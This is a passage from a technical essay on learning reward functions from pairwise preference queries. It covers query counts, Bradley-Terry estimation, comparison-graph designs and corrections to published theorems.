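For the four options this is 6. As worded, the theorem means that some problem has no smaller sufficient set. That can't be right, because the four options have a sufficient set of size 3. The argument supports the slightly different claim that a learner that chooses its queries in advance can't guarantee a sufficient set with fewer queries.

A learner that sees each answer before choosing the next query can do better, because noiseless preferences are transitive. If a beats b and b beats c, the learner doesn't need to compare a with c. Each stage is then equivalent to sorting a list by comparisons, which takes on the order of SA log₂(SA) queries. Over all H stages, this gives the lower bound of order HSA log₂(SA) in Theorem 4.2.

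For four options, the learner needs exactly 5 queries in the worst case. Four answers can distinguish at most 2⁴ = 16 of the 24 possible orders, so four queries are not always enough. Five are always enough if the learner first compares a with b and c with d, then merges the two ordered pairs by repeatedly comparing the best remaining option of each, which takes at most three more queries. The learner finishes after four queries if the true order is a, b, c, d, because it learns that b ranks above c and already knows that c ranks above d, but it needs all five if the order is a, c, b, d.

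| Problem | Queries chosen in advance | Queries chosen one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Four options, one stage | 6 | 5 |
| Ten states, ten actions, one stage | 4,950 | at least 525 |
| Three states, three actions, five stages | at least 180 | at least 95 |

In the last row, each stage has nine options, which form 36 pairs and take 19 comparisons to sort in the worst case. Multiplying by five is valid only if no single query can help sort two stages at once. This is true, for example, when the differences in reward at the first stage are much larger than those at the second, which are much larger than those at the third, and so on. If two trajectories differ at several stages, the answer then depends only on the earliest of those stages and gives no information about the others.

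### Why sorting each stage is not enough

Noiseless answers can reveal only the order of the options when there is a single stage. With two or more stages they can reveal more, and a sufficient set of queries has to capture this additional information.

Suppose the reward of a two-course meal is the sum of the rewards of its courses, and the labeller prefers soup to salad and fish to steak. These preferences don't determine whether the labeller prefers salad with fish or soup with steak. Salad with fish is worse on the first course and better on the second, so the answer depends on whether the difference in reward between soup and salad is larger than the difference between fish and steak.

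| | Soup | Salad | Fish | Steak | Salad and fish | Soup and steak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Second reward function | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Drago and colleagues say only that sorting every stage is "at least" required, so their lower bounds are correct, but the number of queries actually needed can be far higher.

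For queries chosen in advance, we can calculate the exact number. At each stage, two trajectories either use the same option or differ in one of SA(SA − 1) ways. Combining the stages, removing the case where the trajectories are identical, and counting each query once rather than in both directions gives

((SA(SA − 1) + 1)ᴴ − 1)/2

queries that aren't equivalent to each other. A learner that wants a guarantee needs all of them. For any one of these queries, some reward function makes the two returns almost equal while keeping a clear difference in all the others. A tiny change to the rewards then reverses the answer to that query and no other. Two stages with four options each require 84 queries, compared with 12 from the lower bound. Five stages with nine options each require 1,036,535,796, compared with 180.

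Choosing queries one at a time greatly reduces the number needed, but not to the number needed to sort each stage separately. Suppose there are two stages, each with n options at almost equal spacing, and every gap between neighbours at the first stage is slightly smaller than every such gap at the second. The labeller must then compare each of the n − 1 gaps at the first stage with each of the n − 1 gaps at the second, because any one of these comparisons could come out the other way without affecting the rest. With nine options per stage, that takes at least 64 queries, while sorting both stages separately takes 38.

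### What additive rewards save

All these numbers assume that a trajectory's value is a sum of rewards. Drago and colleagues make this assumption because otherwise every trajectory would have to appear in at least one query, since answers about other trajectories would imply nothing about its place in the order.

With three states, three actions and five stages, there are 9⁵ = 59,049 trajectories. Showing each once takes 29,525 queries, and sorting them takes about 850,000, even if the learner chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. Each further stage multiplies the number of trajectories by nine.

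The standard theory of rational choice allows such preferences because, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow any order of the trajectories. An agent with such preferences would generally have to consider its entire past when choosing an action, so Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an axiom to rule these preferences out.

Additive rewards leave only 45 unknown values in this example, but with noiseless answers the number of queries needn't fall in proportion. Suppose each stage has only two options, and call the difference between their rewards the gap. Ordering the trajectories then means ordering all the sums that can be formed from the H gaps. In the worst case, that takes at least 2^⌊H/3⌋ comparisons of trajectories, however the learner chooses them. With 60 stages this is more than a million, whereas 60 queries would show which option is better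 at every stage. So a learner that wants the exact compatible set can still need a number of queries exponential in the length of the run, which the additivity assumption was meant to prevent. With a Bradley-Terry labeller, the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of each gap, so the learner doesn't need to compare the gaps with each other.

The worst case relies on rewards that differ by very small amounts. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) studies a general form of this problem. Each of n items has an unknown weight, certain sets of items are allowed, and a query reveals which of two allowed sets has the smaller total weight, or that they are equal. If all weights are whole numbers between −B and B, on the order of nB log(nB) queries are enough to sort all the allowed sets. Here the items are the n = HSA options and the allowed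 sets are the trajectories, so for a fixed B the number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of options.

The saving in queries comes from ties. If two trajectories have equal returns and the labeller can report the tie, the learner gets an exact equation for the rewards, and a few such equations imply where many other trajectories rank. In the model of Drago and colleagues, the labeller cannot report a tie and instead picks each trajectory with probability 1/2, so the learner would have to repeat the query to notice the tie.

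### Finding only the best trajectory

Finding only the best trajectory takes fewer queries. If the learner can combine options freely, it can find the best option at each stage separately, using SA − 1 queries per stage. With five stages and nine options each, that takes 40 queries, compared with the 95 needed to sort them.

Usually the environment restricts which options can follow each other, as a road network restricts the possible routes, and the best option at one stage may rule out the best at the next. Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove that the number of queries stays moderate even then. For any collection of allowed sets F, finding the best one takes on the order of

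n log²n · log|F|

queries. The logarithm of |F| is at most proportional to n, so this is roughly n² however many allowed sets there are. The computer may still need exponential time to work out which queries to ask. Adapting to earlier answers can also be essential. One of their problems is to find the cheapest set of connections whose removal splits a network in two. When the connections have different weights, any method that fixes its queries in advance needs exponentially many in the worst case.

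These results concern choosing a single trajectory with certainty. If outcomes are random, a policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories, and even the complete preference order may not determine which policy is best. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, identify when the order is enough to compare two policies. One policy is at least as good as another under every utility function consistent with the order if and only if, for every k, it is at least as likely to produce one of the k most preferred trajectories.

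One policy for the four options gives a, b and d with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A second gives a, b, c and d with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 10% and 20%. The first has a 50% chance of giving a, an 80% chance of giving one of the best two, and an 80% chance of giving one of the best three. For the second, these chances are 40%, 70% and 80%. The first policy's chances are at least as high in all three cases, so it is better whatever the exact rewards are. This test doesn't settle the earlier choice between b for certain and a coin toss between a and d, because the coin toss is more likely to give a but b for certain is more likely to give one of the best two.

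### Trajectories that the labeller can't compare

So far the labeller has had an answer to every query. A person asked to choose between a fast route and a safe one might say that neither is better because they can't weigh speed against safety. If the routes were exactly tied, making one a minute faster would settle the choice, but this person might still be undecided. A learner that recorded their answer as a tie would treat the two routes as having equal reward, which the person never meant.

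Drago and colleagues (2025) assume that preferences are transitive but not that every pair of trajectories is comparable. A single number per trajectory can't represent incomparable pairs, because any two numbers can be compared. They therefore give each trajectory several numbers, for example one for speed and one for safety. One trajectory is at least as good as another if it is at least as good on every number, and the two are incomparable if each is better on some number.

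A representation of this kind always exists, but finding one with as few numbers as possible is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe no efficient method exists. Even getting reasonably close to the minimum is believed to be infeasible in general. The 2025 paper gives a method that runs in time polynomial in the number of trajectories but may use more numbers than necessary. It uses as many numbers as there are trajectories in the largest set in which no two are comparable. The number of trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the run, so even this method is practical only for short runs.

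The same paper also covers labellers who can compare everything but whose preferences aren't additive. Suppose a meal consists of a wine and a main course, and the labeller ranks the four combinations like this:

1. white wine and fish
2. red wine and steak
3. white wine and steak
4. red wine and fish

No sum of rewards gives this order, because white wine would need a higher reward than red to be preferred with fish, and a lower reward than red for red to be preferred with steak.

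Drago and colleagues find the closest additive reward by jointly choosing a utility for each trajectory and a reward for each option to minimise the sum of squared differences between the trajectories' utilities and returns. The utilities must follow the labeller's order, with 1 for the best trajectory, 0 for the worst and a gap of at least ε between consecutive trajectories. If the smallest achievable sum is η, Theorem 6.1 guarantees that the best policy for the fitted reward loses at most 2√η in utility.

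For the meal, the smallest sum is (1 + ε)²/4, so the loss is guaranteed to be at most 1 + ε. Utilities only range from 0 to 1, so this guarantee rules nothing out. Many choices of utilities achieve the same minimum. Depending on which one the method picks, the fitted reward ranks either the best meal or white wine with steak highest, so the actual loss is at most about half the range. The guarantee becomes useful when preferences are nearly additive, and if they are exactly additive, the fit can be perfect.

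However, the method doesn't reduce the number of queries. It takes the complete order of the trajectories as input, and determining that order for arbitrary preferences requires exponentially many answers.

### The error from one missing query

A complete set of answers takes so many queries that a learner might settle for an almost complete one. Theorem 4.3 in the 2026 paper by Drago and colleagues is meant to show that leaving out even one query can cause the largest possible error. According to the theorem, if one query is removed from any query set that is minimal for some reward function, then in some problem the Hausdorff distance between the remaining compatible set and the true one is R_max, where rewards range from 0 to R_max. Drago and colleagues conclude that a learner must use only sufficient sets.

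The proof starts from two trajectories that are neighbours in the labeller's order and whose comparison is missing. The remaining answers are consistent with reward functions that rank these two trajectories either way. One such function ranks them correctly, giving the better trajectory almost R_max and the worse one almost nothing. Another does the reverse. The proof takes the difference between these two functions, which is almost R_max, as the distance between the sets.

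But the Hausdorff distance in the paper's formula depends on the nearest member of the other set, and the proof measures the distance to a far member when the true compatible set always contains much closer ones. If the answers are noiseless, shrinking all the differences between rewards changes no answer, so the set includes almost constant functions with every reward close to R_max/2. No permitted reward is further than R_max/2 from that value, so the distance can't exceed R_max/2.

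The four options show that it can reach this limit. If R_max is 1 and the query between b and c is left out of the minimum set, the learner knows only that a beats b and c beats d. Rewards of 0.01, 0, 1 and 0.99 for a, b, c and d fit both answers. In the true order b is above c, so any correct reward function has to raise b or lower c by at least 0.5. Rewards of 0.502, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.498 are in the true order and differ from the wrong ones by at most 0.501. As these four values move closer to 0.5, the distance approaches 0.5.

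Two other readings of the theorem give different constants. One is to rescale every reward function so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1, which removes the almost constant functions. Every function in the true order then gives a reward of 1 to a, while the wrong function above gives it about 0.01. Letting that value approach 0 gives a distance of 1, the R_max that the theorem states. The other reading allows rewards of any size, as the paper's general definition of a reward function does, although the rewards in its environments are bounded. A wrong function can then put c ahead of b by any amount, so the distance is infinite.

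| Answers known | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Each function rescaled to span 0 to 1 | Unlimited rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | infinite |
| a or b, c or d | 0.5 | 1 | infinite |
| All except b or c | 0.5 | 0.5 | infinite |
| a or b, b or c, c or d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All six | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows that the rescaled distance depends on which other answers the learner has. If the learner knows that a is best and d is worst, every rescaled function gives a the value 1 and d the value 0, so only the values of b and c can be wrong.

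The theorem's main point still holds with the corrected constant. With rewards from 0 to 1, the worst-case error is the same after five of the six answers as after none, and it falls to zero only with the last needed answer. This holds for every one-stage problem without ties. An insufficient query set leaves some pair of neighbours in the ranking uncompared. A wrong reward function can then give almost 1 to the worse of the two and everything above them, and almost 0 to the better of the two and everything below them. The distance is exactly R_max/2 for every insufficient set.

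With more than one stage, the error can fall in steps. In the earlier meal example, the choices are soup or salad and fish or steak, and we assume the gap between fish and steak is larger. Without any answers, the distance is 1/2. Once the learner knows the better option for each course, the worst remaining function assigns 1 to soup and almost 0 to the other three dishes. Lowering soup to 2/3 and raising salad and fish to 1/3 makes the two gaps equal, so the distance is 1/3.

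In larger problems, a single missing answer may matter even less. Suppose there are two stages and the labeller has answered every query except those equivalent to comparing two particular options at the first stage. Other answers combine these two options with different options at the second stage. If these still don't show which of the two is better, the gap between their rewards must be smaller than every gap at the second stage. The SA options there have rewards within a range of R_max, so their smallest gap is at most R_max/(SA − 1). Setting the two uncertain rewards almost equal, at their midpoint, corrects the order with an error of at most half that gap, or R_max/16 with nine options per stage.

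## Bradley-Terry answers in a small finite environment: connected comparisons and repeated questions

A Bradley-Terry labeller's mistakes reveal the size of each difference in return, so a small set of queries is enough in the same environment of S states, A actions and H stages, but the learner has to repeat each query many times. Drago and colleagues treat these two facts separately, first with an imaginary labeller who reports the exact probability of preferring one trajectory to another, then with a real one who only picks a trajectory.

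### One equation per query

Take two trajectories that differ only at one stage, where one uses option x and the other uses option y. The shared steps cancel. If the labeller prefers the trajectory with x with probability p, the inverse of the logistic function gives

r(x) − r(y) = log(p / (1 − p))

so each query provides one linear equation. In the comparison graph of a stage, every option is a point and every query is a line between two points. If a path of lines leads from one option to another, adding up the equations along the path gives the difference between their rewards. If the graph falls into two unconnected parts, the learner can raise every reward in one part by the same amount without changing any answer. The answers therefore determine a stage's rewards up to one constant exactly when its graph is connected. (A limited reward range can occasionally help. If rewards must lie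 between 0 and 1 and each part contains both a 0 and a 1, neither part can move.)

The comparisons cannot determine an additive constant for each stage, because every trajectory uses exactly one option per stage. Adding 0.2 to all rewards at the third stage adds 0.2 to every return, so the differences between returns stay the same.

Connecting SA points takes at least SA − 1 lines, so H stages take at least H(SA − 1) queries. With three states, three actions and five stages, that is 40 queries, whereas a learner that fixed its queries in advance would need more than a billion noiseless answers. A query can also change several stages at once, which gives an equation involving several differences. The learner then needs H(SA − 1) linearly independent equations.

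For the four options with true rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, three queries are enough. The labeller prefers a to b with probability 0.574, b to c with probability 0.550 and c to d with probability 0.574. Setting the reward of d to zero to remove the free constant, the learner solves

r(a) − r(b) = log(0.574 / 0.426) = 0.3
r(b) − r(c) = log(0.550 / 0.450) = 0.2
r(c) − r(d) = log(0.574 / 0.426) = 0.3
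r(d) = 0

Working upwards from the last line gives rewards of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 for d, c, b and a.

### The error from a missing link

Without the query between b and c, the learner knows that a is worth 0.3 more than b and that c is worth 0.3 more than d, but nothing connects the two pairs. If s is the reward of b and t is the reward of d, the compatible rewards for a, b, c and d are

(s + 0.3, s, t + 0.3, t)

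where s and t can each be anything from 0 to 0.7, since no reward may exceed 1. With the missing answer, only s = 0.6 + k and t = 0.1 + k remain, for a shift k between −0.1 and 0.1.

The Hausdorff distance between the two sets is the largest distance from a point of the larger set to the smaller one. For given s and t, the error is |s − 0.6 − k| at a and b and |t − 0.1 − k| at c and d, where k takes the value that minimizes the larger error. Both sets are convex, so the maximum occurs at a corner of the square of possible (s, t) values.

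| s | t | Best shift k | Distance to the smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 |

The distance is therefore 0.6. The worst compatible function gives a, b, c and d rewards of 0.3, 0, 1 and 0.7, so a and b are 0.6 too low and c and d are 0.6 too high.

With Bradley-Terry answers, the error at a single stage falls in steps, from 0.9 with no answers to 0.8 after comparing a with b, 0.6 after also comparing c with d, and 0 after comparing b with c. With a noiseless labeller, it stays at half the reward range until the learner has the last answer it needs. The learner also needs the comparison of b with c when the labeller is noiseless, but can do without it under Bradley-Terry if the labeller has answered the other five queries, because the path from b through a to c gives the difference between b and c. In practice,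 comparisons often form unconnected groups, for example when labellers compare only replies to the same prompt.

### Estimating the probabilities

A real labeller gives choices rather than probabilities, so the learner has to repeat a query and use the observed frequency. If the labeller picks a over b in 57 of 100 answers, the estimated lead is log(57 / 43) = 0.28. That is close to the true 0.3, but its standard error is about 0.2, so a second set of a hundred answers could put b ahead.

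With few answers the method may fail altogether, because the formula gives an infinite lead when all the answers to a query agree. Ford proved in 1957 that the rewards that make the observed answers most likely are finite and unique exactly when a path of wins leads from every option to every other (cited in Han, Luo and Xu, 2026, *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*). If the queries form no loops, each query therefore needs at least one answer in each direction. When each of the three queries above is asked five times, the answers violate this condition about 21% of the time.

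Drago and colleagues analyse query chains, in which the labeller compares each option in a sequence with the next. They define the index V of a set of queries as the smallest value of p(1 − p) among them, where p is the probability of one of the two answers. V reaches its maximum of 1/4 when both answers to every query are equally likely, and it approaches zero if any answer is nearly certain. It is 0.244 for the chain a, b, c, d. For the chain b, c, a, d it is only 0.214, because the answer to the comparison of a with d is more predictable.

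Lemma 5.2 bounds the number of answers a learner needs if it knows the index of its chain. It guarantees a total error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof measures the total error by the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared errors, which is never smaller than the largest single error. It has four steps:

1. An option's reward is the sum of the differences between it and the reference option, so errors accumulate along the chain. Solving the equations can magnify them by a factor of about 2SA/π.
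2. To keep the total within ε even if every difference has the largest permitted error, each difference must be accurate to about ε/(SA)^(3/2).
3. A small error in an observed frequency causes an error in log(p / (1 − p)) that is 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. The permitted error in the frequency is therefore only about V times the permitted error in the difference.
4. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability, gives a number of repetitions proportional to one over the square of the permitted error.

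Each query then needs on the order of S³A³ log(1/δ)/(ε²V²) repetitions, and all H(SA − 1) queries together need

S⁴A⁴H log(1/δ) / (ε²V²)

answers, apart from smaller logarithmic factors and provided that the reward range isn't much larger than SA. The lemma concerns chains, but the bound also holds for any other connected set of SA − 1 queries, because no such set accumulates more error than a chain does.

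For three states, three actions and five stages, with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the best possible index of 1/4, the explicit formula in the proof requires more than 1.6 billion answers for the guarantee to hold. At four seconds per answer, the middle of the range that Christiano and colleagues measured, one person would need about 200 years of uninterrupted work.

### Searching for the best chain

The bound is lowest when V is highest. The best chain compares each option with the next one in order of reward, because any connected set of queries must somewhere cross the largest gap between neighbours. A learner that doesn't know the order has to search for this chain. Drago and colleagues propose an algorithm called λ-SQE, for λ-Successive Query Elimination, which treats each stage separately. It starts with all SA(SA − 1)/2 pairs and repeats these steps:

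1. Put every remaining query to the labeller once and update the observed frequencies.
2. Calculate an upper and a lower limit for each query's p(1 − p), by allowing the true probability to differ from the observed frequency by up to √(log(4SA(SA − 1)t²/δ) / 2t) after t rounds.
3. Using the lower limits, find the connected set of SA − 1 queries with the highest index. To do so, go through the queries from the lowest limit to the highest and remove each one unless that would disconnect the graph.
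4. For every query outside this set, use the upper limits to find the best connected set that includes it. If even this optimistic index is lower than the pessimistic one from step 3, discard the query.
5. Stop when only SA − 1 queries remain, or when the best optimistic index is at most 1 + λ times the best pessimistic one.

If λ is zero, the search continues until only the best chain is left, which can take an extremely long time. In the four-option example, the algorithm must rule out comparing a with c, for which p(1 − p) is 0.235, in favour of pairs for which it is at least 0.244. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm is guaranteed to discard this query within about 6 million rounds, and doing so improves the index by 4%.

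A positive λ lets the search stop earlier with a nearly optimal set. The stopping rule guarantees that V\* ≤ (1 + λ)V, where V is the set's index and V\* is the best possible index. Drago and colleagues instead define nearly optimal as V ≤ (1 + λ)V\*, which every set satisfies because no index exceeds V\*.

The full procedure, SERE (Successive Elimination Reward Estimation), runs λ-SQE, then repeats the selected queries as often as the lemma requires and solves the linear equations. With λ proportional to ε/(SA), the total is of order

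S⁴A⁴H log(1/δ) / (ε²V\*²)

which is the same order as for a learner that knew the best chain from the start. The final equations use only the selected queries, so everything the labeller said about the discarded pairs is wasted.

### What the simulations found

Drago and colleagues tested the procedure in randomly generated environments with five stages, either 3, 5 or 7 states, and as many actions as states. They drew rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, 3 or 5, and averaged every result over five environments. The table gives the number of rounds before λ-SQE stopped. The indices are the lowest and highest averages among the five stages.

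| Options per stage | Highest reward | Rounds, λ = 0.1 | Rounds, λ = 1 | Best possible index | Index reached, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 4,300 | 342 | 0.243–0.247 | 0.239–0.244 |
| 9 | 3 | 38,300 | 900 | 0.196–0.225 | 0.194–0.221 |
| 9 | 5 | 191,250 | 4,560 | 0.138–0.188 | 0.138–0.188 |
| 25 | 1 | 2,600 | 300 | 0.248–0.249 | 0.244–0.246 |
| 25 | 3 | 8,600 | 444 | 0.233–0.241 | 0.227–0.239 |
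| 25 | 5 | 25,550 | 654 | 0.207–0.226 | 0.205–0.225 |
| 49 | 1 | 2,500 | 300 | 0.249–0.250 | 0.244–0.246 |
| 49 | 3 | 4,500 | 360 | 0.243–0.246 | 0.238–0.241 |
| 49 | 5 | 10,200 | 474 | 0.232–0.238 | 0.231–0.233 |

A wider reward range lowers the index and lengthens the search, because it increases the gaps between neighbouring options. Adding options has the opposite effect, because they lie closer together. The averages for nine options and the widest range are very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 191,250 ± 234,407.

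Searching more thoroughly by reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the number of rounds by between 8 and 43 but raises the average index only slightly, by at most 0.008. With 49 options, each stage has 1,176 pairs, so 300 rounds at all five stages can take up to 1.8 million answers.

In a separate experiment with 9 or 25 options, Drago and colleagues varied the permitted error ε from 0.01 to 7.5 and measured how well the best policy for the learned reward performed under the true reward. With nine options and rewards up to 5, the average return was 17.85 at ε = 7.5, compared with 17.88 for the optimal policy. An error of 7.5 exceeds the entire reward range, so the guarantee was uninformative, yet the learned reward still produced a nearly optimal policy. The prescribed number of answers is evidently far larger than necessary. The experiments don't include a simpler design, such as asking about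 every pair equally often, so they can't show whether the search is worthwhile.

### Are similar options the best to compare?

Drago and colleagues conclude in their lay summary that the most efficient queries compare "highly similar options rather than wildly different ones". They call this counterintuitive and suggest it may reflect a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model for this task.

For a single answer, this conclusion agrees with standard statistics. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown number. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), one Bradley-Terry answer carries Fisher information p(1 − p) about the difference in reward, if the noise has its usual scale. This is highest when p = 1/2. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which applies experimental design to reward models, gives the example of a chess game between a world champion and a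 beginner, where the result reveals little about either player's strength. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also recommends comparing options with similar rewards, because log(p / (1 − p)) diverges as p approaches 0 or 1.

However, Fisher information gives a smaller penalty for lopsided queries than the bound does. After n answers, the estimated difference has a variance of about 1/(n·p(1 − p)), so the number of answers should grow in proportion to 1/V rather than the bound's 1/V². The extra factor of 1/V comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the variance of a fair coin toss even when the answers are nearly always the same. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance and would give 1/V. For a lead of 3, where the better option wins 95% of the time, the bound requires 31 times as many answers as for an even split, but the variance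 implies only 5.5 times as many.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the choice of pairs hardly affects the information per answer. Even the most lopsided pair has p(1 − p) = 0.197, so it needs only about 27% more answers than an evenly matched pair. The thousands of rounds that λ-SQE used on such environments could not have saved enough answers to justify them.

A more serious problem is that similar options are only useful as links to other options. Suppose a learner has N answers to estimate the difference between x and z, and a third option y lies exactly halfway between them. The learner can use all N answers to compare x with z directly, or use half to compare x with y and half to compare y with z. The second method compares more similar pairs, but each pair gets only half of the answers, and the errors of the two estimates add up.

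| Lead of x over z | Variance, direct comparison | Variance, through y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1/N | 17.0/N |
| 5 | 150/N | 57/N |

The two methods are equally accurate at a lead of about 3.3, where x beats z 96.5% of the time. The direct comparison is more accurate for any smaller lead. So the advice to compare similar options is wrong for moderate differences and holds only when the direct comparison has a nearly certain answer.

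### Chains, stars and other designs

An analogy with electrical circuits extends this calculation to any comparison graph. Each query corresponds to a resistor with resistance 1/(n·p(1 − p)), where n is the number of times the learner asks it. With many answers, the variance of the estimated difference between two options is the effective resistance between them, which is the resistance of the whole network measured between those two points. Resistances in series add, and parallel paths lower the total. Han and colleagues prove that this holds even as the number of options grows, provided the graph meets a condition on how well connected it is. They build on *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023), which related errors to effective resistance under more restrictive conditions.

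A chain puts all its resistors in series. A star compares one central option with all the others, so it needs only SA − 1 queries and no two options are more than two links apart. The next table gives the variance for a and d, the largest for any pair, under different designs for the four options. Each design uses a total of 3N answers, and the table covers both the original rewards and rewards ten times as large.

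| Design | Index | Largest variance | Index, rewards × 10 | Largest variance, rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain a, b, c, d | 0.244 | 12.2/N | 0.045 | 54/N |
| Star around b | 0.235 | 8.3/N | 0.007 | 173/N |
| All six pairs equally | 0.214 | 4.4/N | 0.0003 | 85/N |

With the original rewards, asking about all six pairs is the most accurate design, and the design with the highest index is the least accurate. The chain is the most accurate only with the larger rewards, where the answers to distant comparisons are almost certain. The index is a poor guide to choosing a design because it doesn't account for the number of links between options.

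*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) bounds the total squared error for d options and n answers when rewards have a fixed range. The error is of order d²/n for a star or for all pairs, and no design achieves a lower order. For a chain, it lies between d³/n and d⁴/n. In the paper's simulations, with normally distributed noise, the star and all-pairs designs had the lowest errors, even when the rewards were chosen to be as difficult as possible for those two designs. The bound of Drago and colleagues corresponds to d⁴/n, the upper end of the range for chains.

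The required number of answers grows more slowly for the largest single error, which determines the Hausdorff distance. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, find that d options require slightly more than d² log d answers in a chain and d log d in a star, if the largest gap between compared options stays fixed. A chain therefore needs about d² answers, while the bound of Drago and colleagues has d⁴. Their bound has one extra factor of d because the proof lets all errors point in the same direction, whereas independent errors partly cancel. It has another because the proof bounds the Euclidean norm of the errors instead of the largest error.

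These differences are large even in the smallest simulated environment, which has five stages, nine options per stage and rewards between 0 and 1. Estimating every difference in reward between options in the same stage with a standard error of at most 0.05 takes about half a million answers if the learner already knows the best chain. A star takes at most 163,000, whichever option is at the centre, and requires no search. The guarantee's figure of 1.6 billion is far higher, but it applies to a somewhat stricter measure of error.

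The method of converting frequencies to differences and solving linear equations predates these bounds for reinforcement learning. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, use it with least squares, which allows more queries than the minimum. They show that if each query gets the same large number of answers, the relative error grows with the square root of the number of options when the queries form a line, but stays constant when they form a star. Their guarantee contains a factor of b², where b is the largest ratio between the exponentials of two rewards, and they conjecture that b would be enough. For widely separated options, 1/(p(1 − p)) is close to this ratio, so the conjecture parallels the change from 1/V² to 1/V.

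It also helps to repeat some queries more than others. In a barbell graph, the learner compares all pairs within each of two groups but only one pair across them. Every estimated difference between the groups depends on that one pair, as it depends on the pair b and c in the four-option chain. Li and colleagues propose estimating each group separately and concentrating answers on the connecting pair. With d options, if the learner asks the connecting query d times and every other query once, the error approaches zero as d grows, using about d² answers in total. Their general guarantee for repeating every query equally often requires about d⁵ log d answers.

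The best design also depends on the measure of error. *Reviving The Classics* considers D-optimal designs, which minimise the determinant of the estimates' covariance matrix, a measure of their joint uncertainty. For a connected design with no loops and equal repetitions, the determinant depends only on the product of the values of p(1 − p). D-optimality therefore favours the ordered chain even when a star has smaller errors between distant options. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes another trade-off, in which a larger N widens the gap in reward between compared options but makes the graph less connected. It recommends a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when they are abundant.

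### Impossible trajectories and wrong response models

All of these designs let the learner change one option in a trajectory without changing the rest. In a real environment, a different action often leads to a different next state. Suppose the first action determines whether the second stage begins in state 1 or state 2. Lowering the reward of every first step that leads to state 2 by 0.2 and raising every second-stage reward in state 2 by 0.2 is another case of potential shaping, and it leaves the return of every real run unchanged. A labeller can reveal the change only by judging an impossible run, in which the agent takes an action that leads to state 1 but continues from state 2. If the learner can show only real runs, even the answers to all possible queries may leave more than one constant per stage undetermined.

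The response model must also be correct. With the larger rewards of 9, 6, 4 and 1, the true difference between a and d is 8. If the labeller answers at random 10% of the time but the learner uses the plain formula, as in the earlier mismatch, then even with unlimited answers the learner would estimate this difference as 6.2 from the chain, 5.1 from the star around b, and 2.9 from comparing a directly with d. Comparing similar pairs therefore gives a more accurate estimate here, no matter how much data the learner has. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that if no Bradley-Terry reward reproduces the labeller's preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on how often the learner samples each option.

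Under weaker assumptions, a connected graph may not be enough even to find the order. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) considers a labeller who picks the better option with the same probability, however large its lead. A connected graph then fails to determine the order if it contains a large group of options that the labeller never compares with each other. An extreme case is a star, where every comparison includes a central option b. Suppose c and d both usually lose to b. A Bradley-Terry learner can rank them by how often they lose, but with this labeller they lose equally often, so more comparisons with b won't show which is better.

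## A continuous range of options: when more and more comparisons converge on one preference

If the options are all possible gambles over three prizes, or all combinations of speed and energy use for a robot, there are infinitely many of them, so the learner can never compare every pair. But as it asks more queries, every preference that fits the answers may get closer to the true one. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) gives conditions under which this happens. Its examples come from economics and are gambles, bundles of goods and payments at different dates. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert study the preference, meaning the ranking of the options, and leave numerical utilities, the economists' counterpart of rewards, to a later paper.

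### A preference as a set of pairs

We can write a preference as the set of all ordered pairs (x, y) in which x is at least as good as y. If the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, each pair is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The set is the triangle where x ≥ y for a labeller who prefers larger numbers, and the whole square for one who is indifferent between all options.

The Hausdorff distance, used so far to compare sets of rewards, also applies to these sets of pairs. The point of the square farthest from the triangle is (0, 1), and its nearest point in the triangle is (0.5, 0.5), so the two preferences are 0.71 apart. No two preferences on this range can be farther apart, because every preference's set contains the diagonal (every option is at least as good as itself) and no point of the square is more than 0.71 from the diagonal. A small distance means that whenever one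 preference ranks x at least as high as y, the other ranks some option close to x at least as high as some option close to y.

Chambers and colleagues use closed convergence, which has two conditions. Every pair in the limiting set must be a limit of pairs from the successive sets, and any limit of pairs from infinitely many of those sets must belong to the limiting set. If the space of options is compact (for numbers and vectors, closed and bounded), this is the same as the Hausdorff distance shrinking to zero. If the distance did not shrink to zero, infinitely many of the sets would either contain a pair at least some fixed distance from the limiting set or stay at least that far from some pair in the limiting set. In a compact space, some of these pairs would converge to a single pair, which would violate one of the two conditions.

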